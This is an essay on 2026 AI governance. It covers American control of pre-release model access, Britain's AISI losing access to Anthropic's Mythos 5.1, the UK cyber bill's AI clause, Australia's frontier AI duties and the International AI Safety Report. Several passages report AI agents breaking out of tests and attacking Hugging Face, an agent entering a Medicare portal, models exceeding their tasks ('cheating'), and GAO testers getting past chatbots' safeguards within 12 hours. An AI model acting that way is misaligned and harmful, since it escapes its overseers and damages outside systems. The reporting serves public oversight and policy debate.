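CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Chris Fall left in July and that his predecessor had lasted only days. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

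### From requests to an export order

In mid-June the US government went beyond voluntary review and imposed an export-control order on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order in effect barred foreign users, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and the site's earlier coverage, officials feared a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, while Anthropic considered the weakness narrow. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. A peer then said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. AISI's early access gave Britain no say in whether its citizens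 could keep using the models.

Access returned after weeks of negotiation. Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the American government more early access to its models. The order therefore helped the government get early access, which the June framework had only invited companies to provide.

Before the month was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a single source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time that the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, as Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The company's executives pointed out that the voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's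 Why You Can't Use Them*.

In July two unnamed people told CNBC that the companies would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* treats this as a contradiction, but both statements could be true if officials approve the recipients and leave the release date to the company. In that case, a foreign institute that wants access would still need US officials to approve it.

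The framework was complete by early August. The White House briefed selected companies and decided not to publish it, according to three people quoted in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and the British government did not respond. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described American companies as equally unsure who could join. The secrecy also makes influence harder to trace, because outsiders cannot compare drafts to see whether the framework includes British methods.

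### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and AISI was not among them. ITPro, following the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said it was limiting the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and coordinating with the American government to bring in more partners at home and abroad. This linked the delay to Washington, but Anthropic did not explain who had made the decision.

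Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He reported that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Mint quotes him as writing that AISI could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to learn roughly what the best models can do, since the leading companies are seldom far apart in capability. It is weaker if the aim is to check safeguards, which differ between models. Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards, and testing Astra could not show how well Mythos's remaining safeguards worked.

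On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior administration official, whom Politico did not name, explained the request, and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The report is well supported because anonymous officials from both governments back it, but neither government has published the request.

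The American official claimed that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access unless the Americans had finished their own review first each time. They may have done so with GPT-6 Astra. But AISI tested the original Mythos in April, before the June order on which the review is based.

The reports also differ on how far the government went. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) uses "asks". Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) opens by stating that AISI "won't be granted access", which predicts how the companies would respond. It also counts a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, apparently because the company had launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days before Politico's story. But Politico's story concerned a request, and Mythos 5.1 is the only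 model AISI has acknowledged not getting. "Blocked" is accurate for June, when the government issued a binding order. In September it made a request, and Politico wrote that Anthropic "appears" to have complied. The request probably explains why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, but this is unproven because nobody has disclosed when the government first made it.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", and was working with the American government and the developers. The Indian Express notes that he did not list the other models. Argon is Google's model, whereas the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had opened Argon to selected cyber defenders and early testers on 30 September and made it generally available on 13 October, according to Gulf News' *Google unveils Gemini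 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses* (2026). AISI may have started earlier, but the public record shows only that it was evaluating the model one day before the general release. Narayan did not confirm that AISI had received Mythos 5.1, so this is a partial resolution at best. He also advised anyone who relies on another country's technology to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

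American policy has since moved towards private auditors. Under a September 2026 accord with the White House, leading AI companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports these dates in its coverage of a meeting on 3 December. None of the milestones announced that day gives a foreign government a role.

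### The security argument and its critics

The official told Politico that Washington wants to make American systems secure before the models go to partners. This argument has some force, because a model that can find unknown flaws in common software endangers everyone who runs that software until somebody repairs it, and each additional organisation with access makes a leak a little more likely. Testing had also become hazardous by September, because models had broken into outside systems during evaluations, including, reportedly, an Australian government website. An American official could reasonably want to know what a model does in a test before a foreign laboratory runs its own.

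British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones. Putting American systems first therefore leaves allied systems exposed for longer and delays one of the few teams able to look for the flaws. A British government spokesperson responded that the risks "do not stop at national borders". The Financial Times reported that British officials privately worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a fear in Britain that reviews of frontier AI would become "the sole province of Washington". The American official gave this fear some support by beginning the explanation with "Because they're American companies", a claim about jurisdiction that has little to do with security.

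European objections are harder to document because the EU declined to comment in August. The EU also had less to lose than Britain, since it had not had access to the original Mythos. Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the United States, where organisations from the left and the right jointly asked the White House to release the framework and warned that a lack of accountability would damage public trust.

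### Why money could not secure the access

American policy changed between April and September. Nobody cut AISI's budget in that time, and it presumably got no worse at testing. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos 5.1 was also a more sensitive model, but Anthropic had trusted AISI with sensitive models before.

Early access to a closed model is an input to research, like staff or computing. A rich government can buy more computing and pay higher salaries, but it can't buy early access in the same way, because only a few companies can grant it and their home government can stop them.

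The American government can also put far more pressure on a company than a foreign tester can offset. AISI offers Anthropic free, skilled testing. But the American government had made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. Earlier in the year it had designated the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A company with that history would treat a White House request as close to an instruction, whatever its legal status. Doubling AISI's budget, already far larger than CAISI's, would hardly have changed how Anthropic weighed such a request.

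Britain's former advantage in aviation talks faded gradually, but expertise in testing closed models can suddenly lose much of its value if testers lose access to them. A British law compelling access might bind a company that sells in Britain, but it would do little to secure access to a model the company offers only to Americans.

American control does not extend to Chinese developers, and using it gives foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat the leading American models on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, warned that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". The risk of losing foreign customers may have helped Britain recover some access, but Narayan credited talks with the Americans, and the American reviews may simply have finished.

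### Research that needs no early access

Much safety research can wait until a model is public. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators tested two in a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two in one involving an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past each product's safeguards in less than 12 hours. They combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to produce plans that GAO judged largely viable.

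MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) also reports that GAO acknowledged running too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the products. GAO published the report in November, possibly more than six months after some of the tests, so the companies could have changed their safeguards by then. Even so, a senator who is about to chair the homeland security committee used the report to call for legislation and promised an early hearing. A foreign audit office could run similar tests on products sold in its country, but it would need legal permission, and the tests would come too late for the company to fix problems before launch. The American government can also cut off foreign users of a released model, as it did in June.

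Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, and once testers have downloaded them, nobody can cut off their access. Testers can then examine a model's internal workings, retrain it, and measure how easily someone could remove its safeguards, which outsiders can rarely do with closed models. The American review will cover only closed models, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). A small state that tested every important open-weight release well would therefore provide testing that the American government has decided not to provide through this review. The results would not show how well a particular closed product's safeguards work.

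Private evaluators are another possible source of information about closed models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" to its internal work. Depending on the evaluation, they can see unfinished versions of a model, source code, monitoring systems and training data. AISI reportedly does not get training data. OpenAI said that public reporting was part of the purpose, and a foreign regulator can use whatever the evaluators publish, but it cannot choose what they investigate and will see the results only when the public does.

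Work on methods and standards depends least on early access. A standards committee needs a test procedure that works on any model, and researchers can develop one on open-weight models and released products. They still need to try it on the most capable models from time to time, because a regulator learns little from a test that has become too easy, as AISI's cyber simulations did for the newer Mythos. A laboratory that had tried those simulations only on weaker models could have kept recommending them to standards committees as a demanding test.

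## Turning expertise into national law: the United Kingdom and Australia

A government that cannot rely on companies or allies for access to new models can try to require access by law. Britain and Australia both moved in that direction in autumn 2026. Britain had three years of testing experience and the best-funded institute of its kind, while Australia's institute was less than a year old. Yet Britain's greater experience and funding had not put it far ahead in making law. Only a narrow clause on AI incidents had passed the House of Lords, while the Australian government had announced, but not yet drafted, a whole regime for frontier AI companies.

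### The British bill that did not arrive

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative programme, repeated the aim more vaguely and named no bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate the following year. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

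This reform stalled even though it had looked easy, since it would have written an existing practice into law. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June the newspaper reported a further delay of about a year. Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which peers had just fought the government over for months during debate on a separate data bill.

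The claim that concern about Washington slowed a bill comes from unnamed party sources, but it fits what ministers did in public. In the same month as the first report, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. The copyright dispute would have slowed a bill under any American president, though, so concern about Washington is probably only part of the reason.

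AISI may have made a law look less urgent, because research capacity can take the place of a law, at least for a while. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, answered a written question about the government's planned safeguards for AI. According to Hansard, he pointed to existing rules on data protection, competition, equality and online safety, and said AISI's work complemented them. Ministers could truthfully say that experts were already testing the most dangerous models. As long as the companies cooperated, a law was likely to bring little extra access and risked an argument with them and their home government.

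Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was less patient. In September 2026 its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* pointed out that no British regulator could test an AI system before release or stop the release, and that AISI had no statutory power. It called for a comprehensive bill and a single AI regulator. That month the committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced his own bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban "artificial superintelligence". In describing the bill's background, Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) refers to AISI's research on "cheating", in which a model goes beyond its task or breaks its rules. The research gave campaigners material, but bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support.

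### An AI clause in a cyber-security law

The government chose a smaller bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the security duties of essential services such as health, energy and water. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the bill also extends to data centres and managed IT providers, requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and raises the penalties for those that do not.

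Members of both houses had been trying to get AI into the Bill for most of the year. On 5 February, Ben Spencer, a shadow science minister, moved an opposition amendment in committee that would have required operators to report whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, even if somebody had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Written evidence on the Bill set out much the same idea in more detail (UK Parliament). Regulators would flag incidents that involved machine learning, the national incident-response team would pass them to AISI, and AISI would look for patterns and warn other sectors. The submission cited AISI's report on AI trends. AISI's research may therefore have reached the amendment through an outside expert, although the similarity alone does not show who borrowed from whom.

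In the spring Sobel proposed a "kill switch" that would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Eleven MPs supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, but the government did not. On 14 July parliamentarians complained that the Bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it", Howse (2026) reported in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. Within days the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

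The government still took three months to act. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised to "explore" strengthening the Bill against loss of control, in which an autonomous system escapes human oversight, and to look at how organisations could report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of the incidents.

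A week later the government did table an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers will set out much of the detail in secondary legislation, which is regulations made under an act, after consultation with industry.

Commentators disagree about how far the new clause reaches. Miller, in *Cyber security*, writes that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. In Smith's reading, the law reaches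 foreign developers through their customers, because a developer can count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relies on its model.

The two descriptions are compatible if the clause allows inspection and testing only after an incident, to find out why it happened. The clause would then give Britain considerable power over a foreign developer after a failure in an essential service, but it would not give AISI a right to examine a model before release, which is the access it lost in September. Neither writer is impartial, since Smith fears overregulation and Miller works for HelmGuard, a company with a commercial interest in AI security. But Miller reports that when the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

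Smith also objects that the government introduced such a power at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving about one day for scrutiny. The Lords accepted it, and MPs debated the Bill in late November. ITPro still called the Bill "upcoming" on 1 December. Miller notes that reporting a near miss would remain voluntary. The most distinctive part of the February proposal was therefore not in the text.

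### "Guardrails for growth"

The fullest British plan so far is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the backbench Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee argues that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if people trust the technology. Using OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It also hopes that Britain can sell AI assurance (independent checks of AI systems) and thereby influence how the technology develops.

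The committee found ten gaps in British safeguards. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable. No public body can demand access to a model or an independent check of a developer's safety claims. No rule governs how companies train, contain and use models internally, or what evidence of safety they must have before a release. If something goes wrong, companies need not report it, and no authority can halt a deployment. Victims have inadequate routes to compensation, and whistleblowers have too little protection. The tenth gap concerns the release of open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall once others have copied them.

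To fill these gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, sets out the powers it proposes for a new regulator. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers would have to undergo a new assessment whenever a system's abilities, safeguards or use changed materially. This duty would be important for models such as Mythos 5.1, which differed from its predecessor partly in its safeguards.

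The new regulator would be separate from AISI. The committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence for these decisions, and the regulator would enforce them. The proposal thus divides these roles among three bodies, whereas Bach and Newman treat them as a single regulatory capacity.

In its summary, the committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" and builds the future system around its expertise. It also uses AISI's weakness as evidence for its argument, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. AISI's test results are less prominent. The opening account of the danger draws on hearings and a warning from the head of MI5, and SCL's summary gives more space to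 what former employees and developers told MPs. Developers said they would not release an unsafe model, but each company applied its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had met it.

So the institute's existence clearly influenced the committee's design, which would need another source of expertise without AISI. It is less clear that AISI's research led to the demand for a law, because an MP could have learned from the newspapers that agents were breaking out of tests and that AISI had lost access to a model.

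By convention the government has two months to reply to such a report, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave an indirect answer on 30 November. Speaking to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees, he read parts of a letter from AISI. AISI believed that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed that this was "highly uncertain". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also told the MPs about a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in which the attackers had apparently used AI.

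Burnham responded with a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a call for international agreement on four principles, including prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Burnham also asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. He read AISI's advice aloud to Parliament, which prime ministers rarely do for a research body, and AISI's influence on his agenda is well supported. But the measures he announced for developers were again requests, and he did not announce a bill.

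### Australia's small institute and broad proposals

The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and opened it in early 2026, inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government committed A$29.9 million (about £15 million), which in total is less than a quarter of AISI's budget for one year. Spread over four years, the money would pay for perhaps a few dozen specialists. The National AI Plan of December 2025, which confirmed the funding, relied on existing laws and dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk AI.

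That policy lasted about seven months. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that Labor would legislate national AI standards for AI companies and data centres. On 10 November he and three other ministers set out the part that concerns frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six duties for any frontier AI company that wishes to operate in the country:

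- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage the serious risks of its models;
- allow independent evaluation of them;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the institute would provide technical expertise. According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), officials said the institute would also carry out the independent safety assessments. The law would thus give the institute the access that AISI has to negotiate, while leaving penalties to the regulator.

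The government has not published a draft law. It has yet to say which companies count as frontier companies, what "serious risk" and "rapidly" mean, or how large the penalties will be. It expects to give more details by the end of 2026 and introduce the law in 2027. The table compares the announcement with the British committee's list.

| Gap in British safeguards | What the British committee wants | Nearest Australian proposal |
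|---|---|---|
| Acceptable harms and thresholds | Ministers decide, using AISI's evidence | Definitions still open |
| Access to models | Meaningful access for independent evaluators | Duty to allow independent evaluation |
| Checks on safety claims | Regulator can require verification | Covered by the same duty |
| Training, internal use and containment | Controls during development; power to pause high-risk training | Security controls at every stage |
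| Safety evidence before release | Independently scrutinised assessment | Duty to manage serious risks; no release test announced |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory, including near misses | Compulsory for incidents; protections for reporting near misses under study |
| Power to stop | Regulator can delay, prohibit or suspend | Penalties, but no power to halt among the announced measures |
| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards for such models | None of the six duties deals with it specifically |
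| Liability and redress | Clear responsibility and routes to redress | Changes to criminal law under study |
| Whistleblowers | Protected channels | None among the six duties |

The Australian plan includes the access that AISI lacks, but not the committee's boldest idea, a regulator that can hold back a model. Both are still proposals, and Britain's narrower clause may well become law first.

### What the Medicare breach explains

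The obvious explanation for the Australian announcement is that an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government learned of this only in September. Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the same.

The Medicare breach cannot have caused Albanese's decision to legislate, because he committed himself to legislation in July, before his government knew about the breach. He gave a broader reason, arguing that AI companies and data centres needed a "social licence", meaning public consent to their activities. In November he cited the American midterm elections as proof that he had been right. The attack on Hugging Face may also have influenced ministers that summer.

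It probably influenced what came next. After a company took about three months to report a breach, any government would want to require quick reporting. A multi-agency review led by the prime minister's department made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time. The government accepted them all and published them on the day it announced the six duties. The review also suggested making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. The Australian police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI because they had received no formal report of a crime.

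The other duties have a better-documented source. On 12 October a joint committee of the Australian parliament sent the prime minister early advice by letter, and Piper Alderman found that each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in it. The government describes its plans as aligned with the committee's advice. This is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim of influence, although the government may already have been working on similar ideas since July.

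There is no comparable evidence of the institute's influence. It belongs to the department of one of the ministers who made the announcement, so its staff may have advised on the plan in private. But none of the duties seems to have come from the institute's published findings, and most resemble obligations that already existed elsewhere, such as those in the EU's AI Act. The institute may still have influenced the duties, and it probably influenced who does what, because the government could hardly have given the assessments to an institute that did not exist.

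These two cases make it hard to argue that research capacity produces law. Britain had far more capacity than Australia but spent two years postponing its bill, while Australia reached a broader proposal within a year of opening a small institute. The comparison is imperfect because Australia could read AISI's published results for free and had signed a cooperation agreement with Britain in May, so it may have benefited from British spending.

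A better reading is that incidents produce law and capacity shapes its content. The timing in Britain supports this. AI amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill made no progress before the Hugging Face attack, and the government tabled its own within about three months of the attack. Miller writes that people widely regard the attack as the reason for the clause. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the attack was also among the reasons for amendments by the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko. But Australia had decided to legislate before it knew of its own incident, so a political judgement about public consent came first there.

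The second half of that reading, about content, has less support than one might expect, because expertise has so far influenced the division of labour in the British and Australian plans more visibly than the duties themselves. This could change when officials write thresholds and test procedures, because they will need people who know what a test can measure. Britain has more such people than Australia. ACS asked of the Australian plan, "Where are those people in the plan?" ACS represents technology workers, so it has an interest in the answer.

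### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

Some British peers want AISI to have its own powers. An amendment by the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones, in UK Parliament papers, refers to a proposed clause on the institute's "standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Tarassenko's amendments would also give it statutory powers. Another peer, John Birt, made a different proposal for a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government has resisted.

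The practical case for combining testing and regulation in one body is that few people can test a frontier model well. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool as AISI, possibly from AISI itself. Until then, it would depend on AISI to tell it whether a company had broken the rules. An institute with legal powers could also require companies to hand over models instead of asking for them, and could act immediately on a dangerous result.

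Those who favour separating testing from enforcement can point to the sensitive material that Anthropic gave AISI. A company would be less willing to share such material with a body that could fine it for the contents. A tester that also enforces would have a reason to overlook dangers in a model it had already approved, because finding them would expose its own mistake. Banning a product is also partly a political decision. If AISI made such decisions, its test results would become part of legal disputes, and foreign governments might trust its science less.

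Separate offices do not guarantee separate information, which weakens the argument about candour. If the Australian institute finds a serious flaw during a compulsory evaluation, the regulator will expect to hear about it, and the company will know that. Candour depends instead on rules about how the authorities may use what a company tells them. Australia already has such "limited use protections" for some disclosures about cyber incidents. The parliamentary committee recommended expanding them so that certain information volunteered by a frontier AI company would be harder to use against it in enforcement. The announcement of 10 November did not mention this, though the government has accepted a recommendation to explore similar protections. A company deciding how much to tell the institute may care more about these protections than about whether the institute is separate from the regulator.

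In South Korea, a third arrangement gives the AI safety institute a legal basis through the AI Basic Act. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and it took effect in January 2026. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate such an institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and working on standards. The legal basis makes it harder for a later government to abolish the institute quietly or change its purpose. The Act places the safety duties on developers of very large models, but it gives the powers of investigation to the ministry, so the institute's access to a closed model still depends on the ministry or the developer.

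On balance, the case for two bodies is stronger, provided that the regulator can order access on the institute's behalf and the law limits how the regulator may use information given voluntarily. Australia's plan comes close to this. But a medium-sized country would still have to staff both bodies, and Australia has funded its institute for small-scale advice and research, not for assessing every frontier model on the market.

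Neither design settles what happens if a developer chooses not to operate in the country. The Australian duties apply to companies that wish to operate in Australia, and the British committee acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters outside British jurisdiction. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so its 7% must have other causes. If the AI Act explains all of the four-point gap, the gap roughly indicates the additional share of releases that companies might delay or withhold under stricter rules. However, the EU is a much larger market to give up than Britain or Australia.

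## Publicly funded scientists in other jurisdictions' rules: the International AI Safety Report and the EU Code of Practice

The EU has more power over AI developers than Britain or Australia does, but only its own members vote on its rules. An outside state can still influence those rules if people it has trained or employed help to draft them, or if the drafters rely on evidence it funded. Britain and Canada have links of both kinds, connected through Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, and he chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

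### A British commission under a Canadian chair

The countries that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support an international report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. As host, Britain commissioned the report, and the institute that is now AISI ran the secretariat, as DSIT later told a parliamentary committee. The UK government wanted a summary of existing research, with no new material or policy recommendations. It borrowed from the procedure of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the world's governments. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

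Britain's visible contribution is mainly staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists nine AISI employees in the secretariat, alongside colleagues from Mila, the Montréal AI institute that Bengio founded. In early 2025 the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until the participants agreed on a long-term international home for it. A year later it was still at AISI (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Nine employees are a small expense for AISI, so the Report is probably one of the cheaper things Britain has done in this field.

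The chair of the International AI Safety Report holds nearly all the authority over it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out procedures for the first edition, let the chair, Bengio, appoint the writers and senior advisers and decide the scope and final wording. Each participating country nominates a member of an expert advisory panel, which meets at least twice per edition and comments on drafts. The secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix. Governments have far more control over IPCC reports, because they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

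The nominees listed in the UK government's July 2025 notice on the *International AI Safety Report* included Canada's chief science adviser, a US Commerce Department lawyer and, for Japan, Sony's chief technology officer. The EU's nominee was an adviser at the AI Office, which organised the Code of Practice. Spain's was Nuria Oliver, who co-chaired the Code's group on transparency and copyright. Panel members also agree to promote the findings in their own countries, which gives the Report a route to officials that an ordinary academic review lacks.

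The UK government claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the International AI Safety Report. This is fair if it means that no government could order a change, but too strong if influence includes comments, because government nominees reviewed the drafts. The secretariat also belongs to a government institute, and it advises the chair on whom to recruit and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Britain's clearest influence was on the choice of subject. It asked about the risks of the most advanced systems, and more than 100 experts have since worked on that question. Another sponsor might have started with discrimination or economic development.

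### What rule-makers took from the Report

The most concrete use of the Report is in the EU's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024. The draft explained the choice of "systemic risks" that every signatory would have to assess. One consideration was whether major international frameworks sufficiently recognised a risk. The interim Report was one of four examples, alongside the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, an interim report by a UN advisory body and an OECD paper. It therefore helped to justify the list of risk categories but supplied no definition.

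The Code's risk categories would almost certainly have been similar without the International AI Safety Report. The final safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The appendix that lists them mentions "international approaches" only in general terms and refers to recital 110 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble. That recital already covered the first three risks and, less directly, the fourth through its concern with disinformation. The European Parliament adopted the text in March 2024, two months before the interim Report appeared.

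The second draft had a fifth category, large-scale illegal discrimination. The final Code lists discrimination only as one of many examples that companies draw on when they look for further risks. This change brought the list closer to the Report's original concern with the most capable systems, but the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which depends on "high-impact capabilities", also supported that focus.

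In the United States, the Report gave California's advisers a set of risk categories but had no visible influence on the AI laws that California and New York passed. A working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, which cited the International Report and used its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. SB 53, the California law that followed in September 2025, mentions the working group but not the International Report. It defines "catastrophic risk" by its own thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow the Californian law more closely, does not name the International Report either.

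Several of these texts also share contributors. Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, both of Stanford University, helped write the California report and were vice-chairs for the EU Code. In such a small field, people can carry an idea from one text to another without citing its source.

The connection to the United Nations is looser still. Britain promised in the founding statement that the Report would inform the UN's advisory body on AI, but that is not evidence that the body used it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI without prescribing policy. British influence on the panel is at most possible. The panel's design resembles the Report's, but both also resemble the IPCC, and the UN's advisory body had recommended such a panel in 2024.

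A review that avoids recommendations, such as the International AI Safety Report, will rarely provide wording for a rule, because someone still has to turn a finding like "models may help attackers" into a duty with conditions and exceptions. Some of the Report's contributors did this for the EU Code of Practice.

### How the EU drafted its Code

The AI Office invited applications in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening meeting on 30 September. They divided into four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical mitigation, and governance. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment on each draft in meetings or in writing within two weeks. Developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Member states followed the work through their representatives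 on the AI Board, and the AI Office invited public bodies from around the world as observers.

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code's text. The AI Office chose them from independent experts who had applied, and one criterion was that they had no financial interests in the matter. They had plenty of discretion because the submissions, 427 to the opening consultation and 354 to the survey on the first draft, often contradicted each other. In that survey, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), participants could rate each measure on a scale from removing it entirely to leaving it nearly as it was. On the taxonomy of systemic risks, they had 500 characters per answer but could attach documents.

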